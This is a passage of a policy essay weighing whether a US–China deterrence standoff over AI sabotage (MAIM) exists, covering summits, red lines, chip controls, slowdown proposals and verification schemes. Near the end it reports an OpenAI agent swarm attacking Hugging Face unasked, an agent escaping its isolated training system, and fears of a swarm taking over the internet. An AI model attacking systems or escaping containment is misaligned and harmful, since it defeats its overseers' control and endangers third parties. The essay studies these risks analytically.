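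A frightened state could also release its own AI too soon. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that Washington and Beijing may both understand that the technology is unsafe and still rush to deploy it, because each is more afraid that the other will deploy it first. A threat of sabotage could make this worse by leading a developer to use an unfinished system before someone destroys it.

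Hendrycks and Khoja blame this instability on the race, not on MAIM, and the race certainly gives governments a motive to attack. But some of the measures that MAIM's proponents recommend would also make an attack more tempting.

| Change to the example | Strike at once if the chance that a real bid gets beyond reach within a month is above |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The attack works 90% of the time | 29% |
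| The attack has only a 5% chance of starting a war | 9% |
| The attack works only 30% of the time | Never |

Better sabotage makes the threat more credible but also makes a hasty attack more attractive. Measures that make sabotage less likely to start a war, such as putting data centres far from cities, have the same two effects. Inspections make a hasty attack less attractive, because they give a nervous government a reason to wait for better information.

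Burdette and Demelash would rather make attacks less effective. In the version that Clark quotes, they recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres. Mazarr also prefers resilience, together with mutual restraint and assurance, to threats of preventive war. The last row of the table shows why this approach is attractive, but if attacks rarely work, a state that wants to dominate has less to fear from them.

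A defender of MAIM could reply that stronger threats would deter more bids, leaving fewer to attack. That is true if the rival believes the threats and the other government can see that it is holding back. If the rival's restraint is hidden, the other government still sees an even chance of a bid, and now has a better weapon to use against it.

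## Have governments said or planned anything that treats the standoff as real?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at each of their three meetings between May and November 2026. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting accidents, but neither leader said what kind of AI project he would not tolerate.

A government that shared the expectations of Hendrycks and colleagues might announce a red line, threaten a rival's project or order its agencies to prepare an attack. It could keep the order secret, but it would have to tell its rival about the red line and the threat for either to have any effect.

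### What Trump and Xi agreed

The first meeting was Trump's state visit to Beijing in May. According to CNAS, the leaders told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks on AI. Relations were not especially warm. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal the most advanced American AI.

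The visit also produced a new slogan, "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which describes the whole relationship and not only AI. In nuclear policy, strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first, so the slogan could suggest that the two governments had begun to think about AI the same way. An assessment from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credits the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the slogan mainly as Xi's attempt to extend the trade-war truce and gain time for China, which explains the wording well enough without a standoff over AI.

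American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI again in September, during economic and trade consultations shortly before Xi came to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. At the summit, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. A ChinaTechNews article, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except for the name they use for the technology.

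| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The American name is only weak evidence that the two governments were negotiating over superintelligence. Trump dislikes the term AI and has proposed calling the technology super intelligence instead, so the name could cover an ordinary chatbot. The Chinese version commits Beijing only to talks about AI.

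Neither announcement defines an incident, names a forbidden activity or threatens a response. That alone doesn't show much, because a government is unlikely to put a threat in a friendly summit statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent could speak more freely when he addressed the National Committee on US-China Relations in November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he presented the dialogue as a way to protect both countries from AI's risks and prevent misunderstandings. The channel would let either side promptly warn the other about a serious incident.

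Such a channel would help in a MAIM standoff. If Chinese officials noticed that an American company had moved most of its chips to a secret project, they could ask about it before assuming the worst. American officials could deny having sabotaged a Chinese training run that had failed for ordinary reasons. But two governments that had never thought about sabotage would also want a channel, so that they could hear about an AI system that had escaped its developer's control or attacked foreign computers. We therefore can't infer from the channel alone which danger the governments had in mind.

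The ChinaTechNews headline compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, soon after coming close to war over missiles in Cuba, and both knew what they wanted to prevent. The 2026 announcements are much vaguer about the AI channel's purpose.

*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises between them and communicating better during any that occur. The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel if one of them bombed a data centre. However, the Chinese statement was a page long and gave few details, and Wu describes the memorandum separately from the AI arrangements.

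At their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Xi that as long as they were both in charge, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for coordination to prevent AI security risks, while Trump opposed global rules that could stifle the technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

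Friendly summits can coexist with deterrence, as they did during the Cold War. But nothing in these exchanges suggests that either leader had told the other which AI projects were too dangerous to attempt. Trump's assurance was also personal, and he and Xi will eventually leave office.

### Which dangers do the leaders talk about?

Xi has talked more than Trump about one of MAIM's two motives for sabotage, the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI. He said in Washington that AI must develop under human control and repeated the point in Shenzhen. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), although in Shenzhen he conceded that AI had harmful elements needing careful management. Judging only by their public statements, Xi would have more reason than Trump to stop a rival's project for fear that it was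 slipping out of control.

But Xi has proposed cooperation as the remedy. In July he called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes, and after the September summit China called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Xi also risks little by calling for human control, so the call is weak evidence that he is alarmed enough to attack anything.

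American officials have said more about competition. Kratsios's memo and the September advisory from three security agencies both accuse Chinese organisations of taking American AI on an industrial scale. These serious accusations show that Washington regards AI as a contest between states. The United States has responded with measures including sanctions and export controls, which make it harder for China to catch up. A government can do all this without believing that either country is about to gain permanent dominance.

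### Does either government think in these terms?

Mazarr looked directly for signs that either government expected a sudden, decisive shift in power and was planning to undermine the other's AI industry because of it. He concluded in early 2026 that "neither side seems to be thinking this way".

Mazarr's reasons differ for the two countries. American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. Chinese experts, according to most of the reports Mazarr draws on, expect a gradual competition in which using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model, and they don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They also think open models, though less powerful, have long-term advantages because people around the world will adopt and build on them.

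If this is right, China has less reason to attack and the United States has less reason to expect an attack. A Chinese official who thinks the contest will last for decades and be decided by factories, hospitals and exports would gain little from destroying a data centre in Texas. An American official who takes the US lead for granted may not ask what China would do to end it. Deterrence requires American officials to ask that question, so their confidence weakens the claim that the standoff already exists as much as Chinese patience does.

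Mazarr's view of China has some independent support. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), he says they want to use AI and are developing everything it needs, from chips to applications. The committee was unlikely to be looking for reassurance, since the hearing was about Chinese theft of American AI.

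CNAS's August report examines China's approach from four perspectives and describes it as a messy, still-developing mix, with AGI becoming a higher priority. This doesn't contradict Mazarr's description of China in early 2026, but it suggests that the description could become out of date.

Much of this evidence comes from American researchers describing Chinese opinion. The Fudan assessment is Chinese and fits Mazarr's account fairly well, since it discusses AI as a subject for long-term cooperation. But academics who write for an international audience may not know what Xi's closest advisers fear, and would have good reasons not to publish it if they did. Mazarr is also a critic of MAIM. He studies deterrence for a living, and Chan reached a similar view of China's goals, so his judgement carries weight, but it is still a judgement about what people are thinking.

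American defence planning seems to fit his account too. According to a Defense.info commentary, the Pentagon designs its Golden Dome missile-defence programme to keep working under attack but has not yet fully applied the same approach to AI data centres. If the US government seriously expected China to strike those data centres, it would probably have treated protecting them as more urgent.

Mazarr agrees with Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, that few people are alarmed yet. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change, whereas Mazarr thinks progress will probably be gradual and uneven enough to keep leaders calm. He accepts that attitudes could change if a single, profound threshold appeared and one government faced the possibility of strategic defeat.

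### The proposal to plan for strikes on China

The proposal that came closest to MAIM in 2026 came from a think-tank researcher. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August report by Jacob Stokes, recommends an exercise on American intervention against a Chinese AGI project. Stokes was a national security official in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program at CNAS.

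Several news outlets reported that Stokes wanted Washington to consider bombing Chinese data centres. Some readers objected online that his report contained no such proposal. People disagreed partly because they were describing different things he had written or said.

| Where | What Stokes proposed or said |
|---|---|
| The report's summary and introduction | An exercise on when and how to intervene, preparations to steal AGI technology, and talks with China |
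| Passages that news outlets quote from the report | Sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, and strikes as the most dangerous option |
| An online event on 3 September | Agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures |

The summary and introduction on the CNAS website don't mention strikes. CNAS's own description in *Sharper* (2026) mentions only the choices and risks the two countries would face. Someone who read only these would reasonably conclude that the press had invented the story.

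But the quotations in the press are too specific to dismiss. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes on how a country that was behind might "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on a French technology site, quotes him as calling military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. Stokes most likely discusses strikes in the body of the report but leaves them out of his main recommendations.

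At the September event he said he wanted the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others to start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures. He compared this to the early nuclear age, when policymakers learned how the weapons worked and then used that knowledge to develop policy.

Stokes was describing a very early stage of planning. Officials would first have to decide what evidence would show that China was close to AGI. They would then have to choose targets and weapons, and judge whether an attack would start a general war. CNAS also recommends developing a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and when the leading models pass important performance thresholds. An agency with a finished plan for stopping a Chinese project would already have needed something like this to decide when to use the plan.

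Stokes's appeal suggests that, as far as he knew, no such preparation was under way, since people don't usually urge a government to begin work they know it has finished. The inference is fairly weak because he served under a president who left office in January 2017 and may not know about later secret plans, and anyone who did know about them could not have said so at a public event. But his remarks show that a specialist on US–China rivalry still saw this as work to be done more than a year after *Superintelligence Strategy* had described the standoff as existing.

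The proposal also differs from MAIM in that Stokes was mainly asking how the United States might respond if China made a surprise breakthrough. In 2026 the United States was ahead, and a standoff would require American leaders to worry about what China might do to their own projects. Stokes also doesn't think AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the state that built it would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might not be able to. That gives a government less reason to attack preemptively.

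Stokes has also argued for diplomacy. Before Trump's May visit, he and his colleague Daniel Remler wrote that Trump should talk to Xi about military AI, and suggested that the two countries could agree on measures to prevent accidents.

On 4 September 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site aimed at readers in Canada, published *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary whose headline calls an American think tank's proposal for military strikes on Chinese data centres utterly reckless. It quotes William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who warned that an attack could start a war between two nuclear powers. The commentator says technological competition is no reason for war and accuses some American politicians and think-tank figures of making threats, but notes that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government.

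This is one commentary, and the site disclaims responsibility for its contents, so we can't infer from it what Chinese officials thought. But it illustrates how a standoff might begin by accident. If enough people in Washington discussed bombing Chinese data centres, Beijing might expect an attack that no president had even considered. It might then become more cautious about AGI, as MAIM's supporters hope, or it might hide its projects and prepare its own attacks.

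### Could the plans be secret?

Defenders of MAIM can reply that we shouldn't expect such plans to be public, because intelligence and cyber agencies routinely prepare them in secret. That is a good reason not to treat public silence as proof that neither government has looked for weaknesses in the other's data centres, and it would be surprising if neither had.

But the existence of a plan is weak evidence that leaders expect to use it, because armed forces prepare for many unlikely events. In 1930 the American military approved a secret plan for war with the British Empire, and nobody would now cite it as evidence of a standoff between the two countries.

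Secret plans may also work less well than outsiders imagine. Michael Sulmeyer, a former head of cyber policy at the Pentagon, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that cyber operations have rarely had the broad and lasting effects that people have long predicted. He says attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, to gather enough experts and to work within complex rules on classified information. Secrecy can therefore hinder attackers, although AI may ease some of these difficulties.

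Even a plan that was certain to work would not deter a rival that didn't know about it. Suppose a state would gain 100 units from superintelligence and its project costs 10. An attack would stop the project nine times in ten and do another 20 units of harm. The rival has secretly decided to attack with a probability of 90%.

| Chance of attack, as the racing state sees it | Expected value of racing |
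|---|---|
| 90%, the true figure | −9 |
| 45% | 40.5 |
| 20% | 68 |

The state would hold back if it knew the truth. In the middle row, it thinks there is an even chance that the rival has a plan and a 90% chance that the rival would use one, so racing looks well worth the risk. With these invented numbers, the state has to be about 91% sure that the plan exists before it holds back. If it is less sure, it goes ahead and will probably be attacked, the outcome deterrence is meant to avoid.

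General suspicion might deter governments to some extent, as a threat would. Chinese and American officials know that the other side has capable hackers, and a cautious leader may assume that those hackers have plans for AI laboratories. But a government with only this suspicion to go on doesn't know which projects would provoke an attack. Its leader might worry about every project or about none, and would have no special reason to avoid an intelligence recursion while continuing ordinary AI research.

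The need for secrecy does not fully explain why a government would keep quiet about its red line. Hackers have to hide how they got into a network, because the victim would otherwise lock them out. But a government could still say what it would refuse to tolerate without revealing how it would respond. Nuclear powers do this when they promise to retaliate but keep their target lists secret. A threat of air strikes would require even less secrecy, since China already knows that the United States has bombers.

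Governments may have other reasons for staying silent. A president who declared that nobody may automate AI research would be asked whether the rule applied to American companies. The announcement could also damage a trade truce that both leaders wanted to keep, and might encourage China to declare its own red line.

A leader can avoid some of these problems by making the threat privately, as Chinese officials seem to have done in Geneva when they hinted at responsibility for Volt Typhoon. A similar warning about AI could have reached Washington or Beijing without appearing in the public record. In the United States, though, private companies decide most of what to build. A private Chinese warning to the White House would restrain them only if the government passed it on or ordered them to slow down.

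## Has fear of sabotage changed what anyone builds?

Nobody can hide a gigawatt data centre the way a government can hide its war plans. If American or Chinese developers expected a rival state to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, there should be some sign of that fear in what they build, where they build it and how openly they talk about it.

| What to look at | If deterrence already works | If nobody is deterred |
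|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Developers stop well short of full autonomy | Developers announce it as a goal |
| Dealings with the rival | Offers of reassurance, such as inspections | Secrecy and promises to win |
| Data centres | Fear of attack affects their size, place or design | Power, land and speed decide |
| Security | Protection against state saboteurs | Protection mainly against thieves and criminals |

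A government that had accepted the standoff might leave its data centres exposed on purpose, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. From the air, they would look the same as the data centres of a government that had never thought about sabotage, so the reasons owners give for their choices are better evidence than the buildings.

### Where the data centres go

At the rate Epoch AI measured, the computing capacity of the largest site grew roughly 14-fold between August 2024 and November 2026. Putting more chips at one site speeds up training but also makes the site a better target. A developer worried about sabotage would at least consider several smaller sites, despite the slower connections between them. SpaceXAI instead built the largest American site, in Memphis.

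Cheap land and electricity are enough to explain why there are data centres in Memphis and Abilene, far from China, and in Horinger, far from the sea. China began steering data centres towards its inland regions in 2022, three years before MAIM was proposed. In 2026, Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller were still urging the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, which they would hardly have needed to do if owners were already preparing for an attack.

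The United Arab Emirates is the clearest exception. After Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, Emirati officials began planning to split up their 5-gigawatt campus and perhaps bury parts of it. They feared wartime attacks by a neighbour, not sabotage by a rival trying to stop superintelligence. Still, their response shows that owners can change their plans within months once they take a threat seriously. The lack of any known redesign in Texas or Inner Mongolia is therefore stronger evidence that owners there don't take the threat of sabotage seriously.

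China has also acted on a fear of sabotage, in its choice of chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, contained a hidden way to track it or shut it down remotely. Nvidia said it did not. That November, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. A remote off switch would be ideal for a maiming attack, so this may be the closest a great power has come to redesigning its AI projects for fear of such an attack. However, the same policy brings business to Huawei and protects China against further export bans, and Beijing had wanted both for years. Other Chinese developers kept using Nvidia chips wherever they could get them.

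### Automating AI research in public

The main example of a red line in the MAIM proposal is fully autonomous AI research, which American companies describe as a goal. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) notes that leading companies say they are building automated AI researchers. Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have one by 2028.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told potential investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is overall progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

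Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose important facts, so the filing alone is weak evidence about what Anthropic fears. But Anthropic also let METR investigate the question for 11 weeks and publish its conclusions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributes around 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

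Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is a fear of imitators rather than saboteurs. Anthropic left in the conclusion about how close it was to automating its research, which a company afraid of saboteurs would want above all to hide. The security rules it adopted in 2025 are also consistent with that reading, since Anthropic said they were not meant to stop the most determined state attackers.

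### Why has nobody seen any sabotage?

MIRI's David Abecassis asked this in April 2025, leaving export controls aside, and the question still stands at the end of 2026.

Perhaps no project has reached the point that would trigger sabotage. Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents spent thousands of dollars on experiments, but the best of them achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. Epoch AI's full report, Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), answers its title question "No" based on early evidence.

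Other evidence from 2026 is consistent with this. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

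These findings may not stay true for long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Laboratories have stronger models that outsiders cannot test. Still, the public evidence suggests that fully autonomous research had not begun by October.

That would explain why nobody has attacked, but not why nobody has publicly threatened to. A threat has to come before the act it is meant to prevent, and by the autumn of 2026 at least one American company was saying publicly that AI was rapidly speeding up its research. If the Chinese government regarded a recursion as intolerable, it had good reason to say so then.

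Another explanation is that Chinese leaders may see no bid for dominance to stop if Chinese models are only a few months behind. But a six-month American lead, for example, could grow quickly if an American laboratory sped up while its Chinese rival kept to the old pace. METR estimates Anthropic's acceleration at 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyses the tests, and at 1.4 times when it includes other laboratories' models.

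| American pace, compared with before | Lead after one year, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 7 |
| 1.4 times | 11 |
| 2 times | 18 |
| 2.9 times | 29 |

The real lead would grow more slowly if Chinese developers also used AI to speed up their research, or kept copying American models. But a Chinese official who believed the estimate of 2 would have little reason to feel reassured by a six-month gap. The small gap explains China's silence in 2025 better than its silence now.

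Saboteurs could also be disguising their attacks as the ordinary faults of large training runs. If anyone is sabotaging Anthropic, they have not stopped it from roughly doubling its pace, though nobody knows how fast it would otherwise have gone. Undetected sabotage also would not support the claim that deterrence works, because developers do not change their plans for fear of attacks that they mistake for software bugs.

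The remaining explanation is that nobody is deterred. This is hard to prove, because a state that is too frightened to act looks much like one that never wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja face this difficulty with the American power grid, their example of something that a vague threat protects. The example would be stronger if they could name a government that wanted to black out the United States in peacetime but was deterred.

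China's behaviour on AI is ambiguous in the same way. If Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, as Kyle Chan told Congress, then their failure to bid for dominance is not evidence that they fear American sabotage. American companies provide better evidence because they have announced their goals. If fear of sabotage were deterring them, they would be holding back on something, but they are pressing ahead with automated research.

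A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that fear of sabotage restrains a country. If the country is 90% likely to make no bid for dominance whether or not it is deterred, seeing no bid leaves that estimate at 50%. But if companies would openly pursue automated research 80% of the time without deterrence and only 20% of the time with it, seeing them do so lowers the estimate to 20%.

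It is possible that the American government is worried and its companies are not. In that case, the government should be trying to slow them down. In September 2026, when several of the companies themselves asked to go slower, President Trump indicated that he was not interested, according to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

The best answer to Abecassis combines two of the explanations. No project has clearly crossed the red line, and American developers are approaching it with no visible fear of what a rival state will do.

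### The proposals to slow down

The companies' request is the closest thing to restraint so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that developers must slow how quickly they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. This does not mean halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

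Amodei says two things convinced him. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. The second is an incident that July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked. He worries that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Both reasons concern what AI might do if people lose control of it, not the risk that China will bomb a data centre or corrupt a training run.

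Amodei treats China as a competitor. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects could overtake them. Fear of a rival therefore limits how cautious a state can be in Amodei's plan, whereas under MAIM it is supposed to make states more cautious.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, objects that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI. People were therefore already debating this danger publicly when Amodei explained why he wanted to slow down.

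Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), comes closer to MAIM's red line. It proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which is nearly the same as an intelligence recursion. If Congress passed such laws, the United States would stay behind the line that Hendrycks and colleagues want China to enforce. Chinese observers might conclude that their country's hackers had frightened the Americans. But Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

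On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a way to preserve human control. It also describes the most capable systems as increasingly important to countries' security, which is a reason to build them.

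OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from the isolated system in which OpenAI was training it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind. The pause would support MAIM if this leading developer had given up time in the race because it feared sabotage, but it feared its own software.

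Some critics doubt the companies' stated motives. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei and Altman of wanting to form a cartel and pointed out that they could face enormous legal claims if their models enabled a major cyberattack. Sacks may be partly right, but the motives he alleges have nothing to do with foreign sabotage either.

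China's reaction also fits poorly with MAIM. A government that saw American AI research as an existential threat might be expected to welcome an American offer to slow down. China's foreign ministry instead dismissed Amodei's appeal as fearmongering. Singer attributes this partly to China's fierce opposition to anything that looks like American containment, but thinks its position could change as Chinese companies see more dangerous behaviour in their own models. Chinese officials may also have suspected a trap, since China would eventually have to slow down too. Even so, they could easily have said that American developers were going too far, and they did not.

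### Pressure through chips

The United States puts pressure on Chinese AI development, mainly by restricting chips. Its October 2022 export controls left a large gap, because Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced AI chips that go into data centres providing significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

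The effect could be as large as a successful attack's. Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). That would add about six months to each release cycle, the delay Delaney used to define a serious attack on American AI.

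Unlike sabotage, export controls do not destroy anything. The American government is regulating its own companies and their customers, which carries far less risk of war than breaking into a Chinese data centre. The controls also work too slowly to stop a recursion that has already begun.

The most important difference is that the controls apply whatever China's laboratories do. A Chinese company that promised never to automate its research would get no more chips than one racing to do so. The controls therefore make a Chinese recursion harder but give nobody in China a reason to refrain from one. They have still changed what Chinese developers build, by pushing them towards smuggled chips, foreign data centres and Huawei's hardware.

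They are meant to keep the United States ahead, whereas the standoff MAIM describes is supposed to stop either country from getting too far ahead. If the new rule slows Moonshot while American laboratories speed up, it will widen the gap that gives China its strongest motive for sabotage.

Pressure could work more like deterrence if it came with a condition. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Washington should be ready to use the threat of throttling to bring China into a mutual agreement to pace AI development. They think China would refuse any deal that left it permanently in second place, so the United States would have to accept limits too. China could then avoid the penalty by changing its behaviour, which it cannot do under the chip rules. But each country would need a way to check that the other was slowing down, and Singer describes the science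 of verification as nascent.

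## What would have to be built for the regime to exist?

Most of what would turn mutual vulnerability into a deterrence regime does not exist yet. A government could build some of it alone, but the rest needs the rival's consent and, in one case, chips that nobody has made. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed most of the measures in the table.

| Measure | Who must act | Missing condition it would supply | State at the end of 2026 |
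|---|---|---|---|
| Better intelligence on research | One state | A red line that the state can monitor | Good at finding large sites, poor at telling what runs there |
| Stronger cyberattacks | One state | A threat that works and that leaders would carry out | No public evidence that either state could stop a project |
| A stated trigger | One state | A red line that the rival knows about | Neither government has publicly named one |
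| An agreed escalation ladder | Both | Shared expectations about the response | Talks and an incident channel, but no ladder |
| Inspections | Both | Monitoring, and assurance that the rival is holding back too | Technically possible, but no agreement |
| A promise not to harden sites | Both | An ability to sabotage that lasts | No agreement |
| Joint off-switches | Both, with chipmakers | A quick way to stop a project without bombing it | No working prototype |

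### What a government could do alone

Better intelligence is the least controversial measure. Even Mazarr, who rejects MAIM, wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI programmes, and expects such intelligence to become more important than reports on foreign armed forces. For MAIM, recruiting human sources inside laboratories would take priority over further counts of chips.

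Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to get better at cyberattacks so that they don't have to resort to missiles. But in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI ask whether each side might use up its methods of attack while the other strengthened its defences. To avoid running out, a state would have to keep finding new ways into its rival's networks for as long as the standoff lasted.

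A stated trigger would be the easiest part of the regime to build, because a foreign ministry could just publish one. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend tying the threat of sabotage to concrete national security interests as well as to risky methods such as a recursion. But if a government names a red line and then fails to notice when its rival crosses it, the rival will take the next warning less seriously. The statement is therefore worth little until the government can gather the intelligence needed to enforce it.

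### What the two governments would have to agree

With an agreed escalation ladder, each government would know what to expect after a provocation and what it need not fear. Barnett and Scher want a ladder with no large jumps in severity and with clear ways to back down. They suggest a state might also show in advance that its strikes would hit data centres and not cities.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September could carry warnings about such steps, but the steps would still have to be defined. The two leaders have also agreed that humans must decide on major military actions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Without a way to check, each government has to trust the other to comply, and the same would be true of a promise not to start a recursion.

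Inspections would help with that. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements describes inspectors who visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. Governments could start almost immediately with existing technology. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI chips, also lists physical inspection as ready to use. But counting chips reveals little about what they are computing.

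Hendrycks and colleagues also want an understanding, modelled on the ABM Treaty, that neither side will fortify its data centres. Barnett and Scher suggest a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines. Each government could probably check much of this by satellite, since it is hard to hide the excavation of a site large enough for a million chips.

Improvements to software, however, don't show up in photographs. If a laboratory used its own AI to find and fix the weaknesses in its network, the rival might learn of this only when its cyberattacks stopped working. An agreement could therefore keep data centres exposed to missiles long after hackers could no longer get in. The threat of sabotage would then depend on missile strikes, which are more likely than cyberattacks to start a war.

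A joint off-switch would avoid that. In the most detailed design that Ansari reviews, each chip contains thousands of tiny security blocks, each controlling an essential part of it. The blocks need a new cryptographic licence periodically, and the chip stops working if the licence expires. If every licence needed signatures from both Washington and Beijing, either could halt the other's projects by refusing to sign. This would be more certain to work than most kinds of sabotage and would not require a missile strike.

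During a dispute over tariffs, either government could also shut down the computers that the other's banks and hospitals use by refusing to sign. China's internet regulator has already shown its distrust of remote switches by summoning Nvidia over concerns that the H20 chip had one.

The hardware is also years away. Ansari rates off-switches as needing more research, and joint control by several governments as speculative. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that these would take another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, years after Sam Altman's 2028 date for an automated AI researcher.

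### Checking what chips are doing without exposing secrets

An inspector might be able to identify a recursion by reading a laboratory's code and records, but no laboratory would want a rival state's agents to do that. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to prove what a data centre has computed without revealing the details.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. Equipment on the cables computes hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone with the original data can reproduce, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from it to the data. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, and later picks some at random and challenges the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there repeat the work and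 check it against what the owner declared, without showing the data to the inspectors.

A few thousand random checks would be enough to catch even a small fraud. If the owner has misreported 0.1% of the records, each check has a 99.9% chance of missing the fraud. The chance that 3,200 checks all miss it is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%. The inspectors would therefore have about a 96% chance of catching the owner, however much traffic there was.

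Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other, because simple optical splitters let each side watch what the equipment sends. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

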